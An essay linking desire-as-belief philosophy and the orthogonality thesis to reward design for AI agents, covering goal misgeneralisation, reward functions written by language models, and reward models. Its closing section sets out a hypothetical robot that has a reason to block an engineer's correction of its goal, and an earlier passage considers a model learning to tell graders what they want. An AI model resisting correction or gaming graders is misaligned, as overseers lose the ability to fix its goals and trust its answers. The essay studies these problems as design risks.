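*Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’* (Campbell, 2017) recounts Lewis's reply that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = C(G|A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. Rational agents with the same initial beliefs and evidence would then all have the same desires. Lewis didn't try to refute that view, but he had set out to test one that allowed such agents' desires to differ. Campbell thinks Price could reply that each agent may have its own version of G. Price's equation does make it harder to say when a desire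 is false, though. The farmer's conditional belief, like a bet called off if the weather stays dry, concerns only the case in which it rains.

Campbell also argues that if the view Lewis attacks were true, the probability of A° would have to equal a conditional probability, so Lewis wasn't entitled to treat A and A° as independent propositions. But any two ordinary propositions divide the possibilities into four, as in the farmer's table. Campbell's objection therefore needs a special proposition whose probability always equals a conditional probability. Lewis argued in 1976 that there is no general way to construct such propositions, a result Campbell considers controversial.

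Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, recommends a different principle, that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness. He argues that it is consistent with decision theory and that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it. If both sides can accept it, it doesn't settle whether a desire is a kind of belief. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* proves that this principle, too, can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases.

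Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's proof but note that it keeps A° fixed while the agent's probabilities change. They instead let A° depend on the agent's state of mind. If "rain is good" means "I approve of rain", for example, it can express a different proposition whenever the speaker's attitudes change. Lewis objected that this makes the condition too easy to meet, because some proposition will nearly always have the right probability. After talking to her neighbour, the farmer might also give a probability of 0.6 to a ten-sided die landing on 6 or less, but that is not a belief that rain is good. Hájek and Pettit answer that established ethical theories supply more sensible candidates. On one such theory, the right action is the one with the highest expected goodness by the agent's own estimates.

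This solution allows desires to correspond to true or false beliefs but changes what those beliefs are about. B's desire for the harmful food might correspond to the belief that it approves of eating, or that eating is best by its own estimates. Both beliefs could be true without containing any information about whether the food is nourishing.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, distinguish facts about how things are from facts about what is good. They describe each possible world as a pair of states, one for each kind of fact, and set its probability to the product of the two states' probabilities. Learning a fact about how things are then leaves beliefs about goodness unchanged, so desire and belief can remain equal.

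The farmer's evidence doesn't fit this arrangement, because her neighbour's remark connected whether it would rain with whether rain was good. If she now learned that it would rain, her belief that rain was good would fall from 0.75 to 0.6. Bradley and List see no reason why her desire for rain shouldn't fall too, so in such cases they reject Lewis's premise that learning A can't change the desirability of A. Three claims can't all be true: that desire always equals belief in goodness (which Humeans reject), that learning A never changes the desire for A, and that A and A° are sometimes correlated.

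In Bradley and List's defence of the thesis, the version they find least objectionable applies only to complete descriptions of the facts other than what is good. For a forager, such a description would already include whether the food was nourishing. The forager's inherited desire to eat could be right or wrong about whether eating in that situation was good, but it couldn't supply that fact about the food.

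### Intelligence and final goals

In "The Superintelligent Will" (2012), Nick Bostrom proposed the orthogonality thesis, which is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends. The thesis is only about which combinations are possible, so it could be true even if the process that produces agents tends to favour some combinations over others.

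A goal can carry information even if desires can't be true or false. Suppose 100 foragers live where a certain food is nourishing, and selection has given a taste for it mostly to those that can't work out its benefits.

| | Has the taste | Lacks the taste |
|---|---|---|
| **Understands nutrition** | 5 | 45 |
| **Does not understand nutrition** | 45 | 5 |

All four combinations of nutritional knowledge and the taste exist among foragers, yet a forager's knowledge is good evidence about its goals. Learning that a forager understands nutrition lowers the probability that it has the taste from 0.5 to 0.1. This conflicts only with the stronger claim that goals and knowledge are fully separate, with neither providing any information about the other. Another reason to doubt that claim is that a change in beliefs can be offset by a change in utilities without altering behaviour, so an observer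 may be unable to tell how much of a choice comes from each.

An agent with an informative goal can also become much more intelligent without losing the goal. B could learn everything about nutrition and still like the food, because its taste never depended on its beliefs. Some goals do require understanding, since an agent that can't represent diamonds can't want them as diamonds. Bostrom allows for this with the phrase "more or less", and accepts that a very simple system might be unable to have very complex goals.

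The idea that desires are beliefs about an objective good is a more serious challenge to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. If understanding what is good always produced the matching desire, an agent that fully understood it could not have entirely different goals. Bostrom answers that an agent could be superb at prediction and planning but lack whatever else moral understanding requires, which depends on his narrow definition of intelligence. If intelligence included knowledge of what is good, the thesis could fail at the highest levels of intelligence, but only because of facts about value. Those differ from the facts about past environments that a taste for nourishing food reflects.

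## Which knowledge to put into the goals of artificial agents

An engineer can build an agent without settling whether desires can be true or false, but she has to decide how to give the agent her knowledge of its environment. She can reward only the final outcome and either teach the agent the relevant facts or let it discover them. She can also reward intermediate steps, such as drinking in the hungry-thirsty world, and leave the facts implicit in the reward.

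Suppose a delivery robot can save 2 units of time by taking a shortcut across a yard. In winter the yard is icy, and the robot would slip there with probability 0.25. The penalty for a slip is 20, so the expected penalty for taking the shortcut is 5. This is more than the 2 units saved, so the robot should go round. The engineer can get it to do so either by telling it how likely it is to slip or by adding a penalty of 5 for entering the yard.

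In spring the probability of slipping falls to 0.01. A robot that treats the risk as a fact can revise its estimate, take the shortcut and gain 1.8 per trip. A robot whose goal includes the penalty can learn the same thing about the ice but will still go round, because under that goal the shortcut is a loss of 5.2.

The penalty is still sometimes the better choice. As with inherited tastes, much depends on who has the more precise information. The engineer's penalty prevents accidents if she knows the local winters and the robot has no way to detect ice, but it mostly hinders a robot with good sensors if she is working from a map. How long the fact will stay true also matters. A penalty for driving down stairs will probably suit a wheeled robot for as long as it exists, whereas one for a particular yard may be wrong within months. A robot that plans only a few steps ahead may need the penalty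 even if it knows about the ice, because it would enter the yard before it considered the risk of slipping.

The designer also has to consider who can correct the fact later. The robot can use evidence to correct its estimate of the risk from the ice, but the penalty stays until someone changes the reward function. If she supplies both the estimate and the penalty, the robot counts the same risk twice.

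### What people put into rewards

Engineers often choose rewards by trying them out. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, by Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), includes a survey of 24 practitioners, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same practice among researchers who train simulated cars. For eight publications, researchers described how they had designed the rewards, and in all eight cases they had adjusted them by hand until the car learned to drive acceptably.

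To see how well this works, Booth and colleagues asked 30 people to train an agent for a version of the hungry-thirsty task. The agent lives for 200 steps, and its score is the number of steps on which it isn't hungry. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Each received $40, and those with the ten best agents received another $10. The study calls the participants experts, though 29 were students (17 doctoral, 5 master's and 7 advanced undergraduate) and one was a postdoctoral researcher.

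Rewarding the agent only for not being hungry would have been enough, since every available algorithm could learn from that reward, but 97% of participants added something else. Booth and colleagues calculated the best possible behaviour under each submitted reward and checked whether it would get the best score. It did for 83% of participants when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but for only 47% when they were as far apart as possible, so the other 53% had submitted a reward that described the wrong task in at least some layouts.

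One participant's rewards show how a fact about the layout can get into a goal unnoticed:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | −0.05 | 0.5 |
| **Not hungry** | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An agent that stays by the water gets a reward of about 0.5 per step without ever eating. At the food it gets 1.0 per step until it becomes thirsty, which takes about ten steps on average, so it gains about 5 by going. On the walk back, thirsty, it gets 0.55 less per step than if it had stayed. If the water is 3 steps away, it loses 1.65 on the walk and the trip is worthwhile. If the water is 9 steps away, it loses 4.95, almost the entire gain, and it will often become thirsty before it reaches the food. These rewards are right only if food and water are close together, an assumption the participant never stated and may not have noticed.

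Most participants (83%) chose rewards by ranking the four conditions from best to worst. This can go wrong because the agent maximises its total reward over time, and the reward from an acceptable condition can add up to more than the reward from a good one that is hard to reach. One participant ranked being hungry but not thirsty second and gave it a reward of 0.3. Under that participant's rewards, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink forever. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate.

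### Rewards fitted to one learner

A reward that helps one learner may also fail with another. Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 reward functions on Q-learners with different settings and ranked them by the scores they led to. They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. The correlation between the rankings for discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07. Ignoring ties, a reward function that beat another under the first setting had only about a 54% chance of beating it under the second. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11.

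Many of these reward functions were probably poor under every setting, and luck partly determines how poor performers rank, so the correlations may exaggerate the problem. But some of the differences were too large to be luck. One reward function gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 1,000 further runs, agents with a discount factor of 0.8 spent roughly 94,000 of their 400,000 steps without hunger, while agents with a discount factor of 0.99 spent about 13,000.

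Booth and colleagues also looked for this kind of overfitting among the participants. They took the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, and retested all their attempts with three standard algorithms. For 15 of these participants (68%), an earlier attempt did clearly better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant tried a reward function that scored 138,092 with the DDQN algorithm, but later submitted one that scored 1,031.

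This definition of overfitting is rather generous. Participants tried about four reward functions on average, so with three algorithms, an earlier attempt had about nine chances to beat the final one. Still, the result matters for reading facts from a reward function, because the participants' rewards partly encoded which algorithm and settings they were using, and that information became misleading once somebody changed the learner.

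One remedy is to have people judge whole courses of behaviour instead of single conditions. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh et al., 2025) proposes a measure of how well a reward function matches a person's preferences. The person ranks several possible histories of the agent, and a version of Kendall's tau compares this ranking with the ranking by total reward. In one of the paper's examples, a safe drive earns 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected total of 4, so it ranks above staying parked. Someone who would rather stay parked than accept a 10% chance of a crash can see that the crash penalty is too small.

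Muslimani and colleagues tested the measure on 11 practitioners choosing between reward functions for the hungry-thirsty task. With it, they were 41% more successful at picking reward functions that led to good performance, and 82% preferred having it. The study was small, and the measure helps only with histories that the designer thought to compare. For example, a designer who never considers food and water being in opposite corners won't rank the agent's behavior in that case.

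### Goals learned from a coincidence

An agent can also acquire a goal that its designer never wrote. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designer rewarded.

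The designer's reward was correct here, but during training "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward, just as foragers B and C behaved identically at their first meal. The agent seems to have turned a fact about the training levels, that coins are at the right-hand end, into a goal.

The agent might instead have a false belief about where coins are. To narrow down the possibilities, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. Yet the part of its network that estimates future reward gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to those estimates. The agent's behavior and its reward estimates therefore favored different places, and neither was the coin's location. This fits a misdirected goal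 better than a mistaken belief about coins, but the network has no separate parts for goals and beliefs that an observer could examine.

How often an agent collects the coin is weak evidence that the coin is its goal. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected 59.13% of the moved coins, while a baseline agent collected 55.50%. The trained agent could have collected slightly more because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

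Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is more like the taste for food. An agent in a maze collected keys and used them to open chests, and it was rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable, but in the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Keys had been scarce in training, and the agent went on valuing them as if they were still scarce.

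A little variety in training can prevent the mistake. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents learned to find coins anywhere in a level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. Varying the coin's position breaks the link between the coin and the end of the level, so going right no longer earns as much reward as getting the coin.

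A designer can only break a coincidence she has noticed, so later research has tried to find the informative levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) selects training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score and the agent's actual score. Suppose an agent that always runs right scores 0 on two levels. On the first, the coin is in the middle and the best possible score is 10. On the second, no agent can reach the coin, so the best possible score is 0. The agent's regret is 10 on the first level and 0 on the second, so it trains on the first, where running right and reaching the coin require different behaviour. A method that selected levels only by low scores could not tell the two apart and might train the agent on the impossible one. The paper reports that selecting levels by regret helps reduce misgeneralisation, and that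 selecting them by low scores can fail when some levels offer little reward to any agent.

### Goals that survive further training

Developers now train their most capable systems in several stages, so an agent may carry goals from one stage into the next. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied this with simple agents in mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second object. Brown and Young tested 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, including some with colours and shapes the agents had never seen.

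The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young scored each object for each agent, based on some of the agent's choices, and could predict with almost 90% accuracy which object in a new pair the agent would reach more often. Training didn't require this consistency, since each maze had contained only one object. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with an agent trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The feature that ends up in a goal apparently depends on the details of the objects and the network, and a designer can't easily guess it in advance.

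Agents continued to value features of their first object after they had learned to pursue the second. If the two objects shared a feature, the first goal made it harder for a new one to form. For example, an agent that learns to reach red diamonds and then red crosses already values red when the second stage begins, so it can succeed without learning much about crosses. It ends up valuing crosses less than it would have if the first object had been black. Reversing the order of the stages can therefore change what the agent ends up valuing.

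In these experiments, the first object was absent from the second stage, so training didn't penalize an agent that still wanted it. The results show only that goals can survive training that doesn't contradict them. The agents were also tiny compared with current language models. Even so, a developer who expects a later stage of training to remove an outdated fact from a model's goals should make sure that this stage includes situations in which the old goal leads to a worse result.

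### Rewards written by language models

Language models can write reward functions as computer programs, using what they learned from text about how bodies move and how objects work. For instance, a reward for moving a robot's hand towards the handle of a cabinet encodes the fact that the cabinet opens by its handle. The robot doesn't need to know this, because the language model learned it from people's writing.

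*R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for improving such programs. A language model first reads a description of the task and the code of the simulated environment, then writes a set of candidate reward functions. The researchers train a separate agent with each candidate and measure how well it does the task. The five best candidates go into a pool. In every later round, the language model writes 16 more, using three sets of instructions. With the first it writes kinds of reward that differ from those in the pool, with the second a more stable version of the best candidate, and with the third a combination of two good ones. A new candidate that beats the worst member of the pool replaces it. Early rounds mostly produce new ideas, and later rounds refine them.

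As in Singh and colleagues' search for optimal reward functions, the agent never receives the task score. But here a language model proposes the candidate reward functions, which Singh and colleagues had to list themselves.

Chang and colleagues compared the results with those from rewards written by the environments' designers, rewards from an earlier language-model method called Eureka, and a reward given only for completing the task. The table shows four of their six tasks in the IsaacGym simulator, each with its own scale.

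| Task | Reward for completion only | Human-written | Eureka | Chang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1.00 | 6.33 | 6.59 | 7.26 |
| AllegroHand | 0.06 | 11.37 | 19.24 | 23.45 |
| FrankaCabinet | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand | 0.05 | 6.94 | 4.93 | 8.96 |

The new method averages 2.49 over the six tasks, on a scale where the completion-only reward counts as 0 and the human-written reward as 1. Most of that comes from the cabinet task, where the human-written reward did so badly that the new method scores about 8. Without that task, the average is about 1.36, which is still better than the human-written reward.

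The first column is strong evidence that built-in knowledge helps. Agents rewarded only for completing these tasks learned almost nothing, because they hardly ever completed one by accident. But the method automates the trial and error that misled people in the hungry-thirsty study. It selects programs by how well they train one learner, so the programs may be fitted to that learner. Chang and colleagues retest the winning program with five different random seeds, which guards against luck but doesn't show whether the program would suit another learning algorithm.

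Other methods get the knowledge from different sources. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, by Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), keeps a table of which measurements earlier reward programs used and how successful those programs were. If a program that used four measurements succeeded 80% of the time, each measurement gets a credit of 0.2. This method of assigning credit is crude, since three of the measurements may have contributed nothing, but the table shows the language model what has worked in this environment, which it could not have learned from text. Heng and colleagues also noticed that the user who describes a task and the expert who defines success may want different things, so they have a second language model reconcile the two before the search begins.

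For some tasks, nobody can define success in code. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas et al., 2024) gives the example of driving well, which people can recognise but find hard to describe. Human judges watched pairs of video clips, 30 to 40 seconds long, chose the one with the better driving and noted what was good or bad about it. GPT-4 then used these judgements to revise the reward programs. The revised code, which an engineer can read, therefore contains some of what the judges knew but could not have written down.

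A search for goals can also work without a given task or any outside measure of success. In Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama's *Habitats* (2026), language models write many different reward programs for the same environment, and each program trains an agent. A program survives if its agent scores higher on it than every other agent and also does better than random behaviour. This selects for goals that agents can learn to achieve and that differ from one another. Such goals may reflect what is possible in an environment, but not which of the possible things are worth doing. The resulting skills still helped on ten new tasks in a card game. An agent that learned to choose among the skills for 10,000 episodes did better than agents trained from scratch on the particular task for 20,000, although learning the skills had also taken training.

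### Answer keys, rubrics and ratings

Developers often reward language models for correct answers. In the simplest method, a program compares the model's answer with an answer key and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. This works well for arithmetic, where the answers don't change. But suppose an answer key from before 2006 lists nine as the number of planets orbiting the Sun, because astronomers had not yet reclassified Pluto. A model that correctly answers "eight" gets 0, and training will push it towards "nine".

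The model may now believe that there are nine planets, or it may still believe that there are eight and have learned to say what the grader wants. Both models would get the same score, but if asked to list the planets for a purpose unrelated to the test, the first should include Pluto and the second should not. A developer who wanted to correct the error would also need to know which had happened, because new evidence about astronomy might be enough to correct the first model but wouldn't help with the second, which already believes that there are eight.

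A rubric gives points for several features of an answer, and often a language model does the marking. Suppose a medical rubric gives points for advising patients to begin a screening test at 50. If doctors later lower the recommended age to 45, the rubric will penalise the better advice. The designer could instead give the points for "the age in the current guideline". This states the aim and leaves out the fact, so it won't go out of date, but the marker has to know or look up the current guideline. If the marker is less reliable than the designer, the fixed number may be safer, provided somebody checks it regularly.

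When no key or rubric will do, developers train a reward model, a network that learns from human ratings to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Such models commonly assume that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*ᴬ − *r*ᴮ))

where *r*ᴬ and *r*ᴮ are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose 70% of raters share a popular misconception and so prefer an answer that repeats it, while the other 30% prefer the correct answer. To match their choices, the reward model has to give the false answer about 0.85 more than the true one, since ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. Collecting more ratings from the same people would only make that figure more precise. This follows from how the model fits its data, but how often it happens depends on how much the raters know and whether they check.

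Reward models are also brittle and vulnerable to overoptimisation, according to Bolouri and colleagues. A model trained hard enough against a reward model will find answers that the reward model scores highly but people would not like. Reward models are also hard to inspect. Hazra and colleagues call them black boxes, in contrast to the readable programs that their own method produces. If a program contained the outdated screening age, an engineer could search for the number 50 and change it. In a reward model the same fact would be spread over many weights, and she might not discover it until she tested the right question.

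### Rules and the reasons for them

AI companies also publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic's constitution of 2026 generally favours good judgement over fixed rules and explains the reasons for much of what it asks, but it keeps a short list of things the model must never do. OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on specific rules and on an order of authority that determines whose instructions take priority. Developers and users can change only some of these rules. The Model Spec also gives reasons for many of its rules, so the two documents differ mainly in emphasis.

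The difference matters because a rule often depends on a fact that it leaves out. Like the robot's penalty, "Don't enter the yard" works without any knowledge of ice and still applies after the ice has melted. "Don't enter the yard, because it is icy and you might fall" includes the fact. A robot that understands the second version can take the shortcut in spring and work out that it should also avoid an icy car park.

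But giving reasons also relies on the agent to judge correctly when they apply. A robot with a poor thermometer might wrongly conclude that the ice had gone, and someone who wanted to damage the robot could lie to it about the weather. An absolute rule protects against both. It therefore makes sense to use an absolute rule where a single mistake would be very harmful and exceptions are rare, and to give reasons where circumstances vary and the agent's judgement is good. A published document also doesn't determine what a model learns from it. If training rewards the model only for following the rule in icy conditions, the model may develop a plain aversion to yards, whatever reasons the document gave.

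### Weak learners and capable ones

The case for putting knowledge into goals is strongest for weak learners, such as the simulated robots that learned almost nothing when rewarded only for completing the task. Langosco and colleagues accept that limited agents often do better with a substitute goal, although their experiments examine how such goals go wrong.

Even for these learners, a reward is limited, like an innate taste, to what it can detect. *Reward Function Design*, a post comparing rewards for artificial agents with human drives, points out that genes can build a circuit that makes seeing a spider unpleasant, but can't build a detector for having good reason to think that one is nearby. An animal that learned only from this circuit would eventually discover that closing its eyes stopped the unpleasantness. The post suggests that brains avoid this with a learned predictor that feeds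 into the reward, so that just thinking of a nearby spider is also unpleasant. An engineer could try something similar, but she would have less control over the reward because it would depend partly on what the predictor had learned.

The case for teaching facts is stronger with a capable agent, because the agent can make better use of them and because a fact built into its goal may be harder to correct. Suppose the delivery robot still has its winter penalty in spring, expects to make 100 more deliveries, and can foresee that an engineer is about to remove the penalty. If the penalty stays, the robot will go round each time and lose 200 units of time in total. If the engineer removes it, the robot will take the shortcut every time, which its present goal counts as a loss of 520, or 5.2 per crossing. The robot therefore has a reason to prevent the change, worth 320 by its present goal. A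 robot that merely overestimated the risk of slipping would have a reason to accept correction, because its goal would be to lose as little as possible to delays and falls, and a more accurate estimate would help it do that.

The robot is hypothetical, but people do something similar. *Reward Function Design* points out that many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though it would be rewarding, and that some opioid addicts take naltrexone, which blocks the drug's effects. They act on their present values to stop a reward from changing those values. Most of us would approve, but the same behavior in an artificial agent would be a problem for an engineer relying on the reward to correct the agent's goals.

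The engineer can't avoid the difficulty by training the agent until its goals match the reward perfectly. According to the post, an agent trained for too long learns to exploit the reward function's mistakes, while one trained too briefly keeps the mistakes already in its goals. The post offers no general solution, but in the robot's case the engineer could avoid the conflict by removing the penalty as soon as the robot can estimate the risk of slipping for itself, and before it can anticipate and resist the change.
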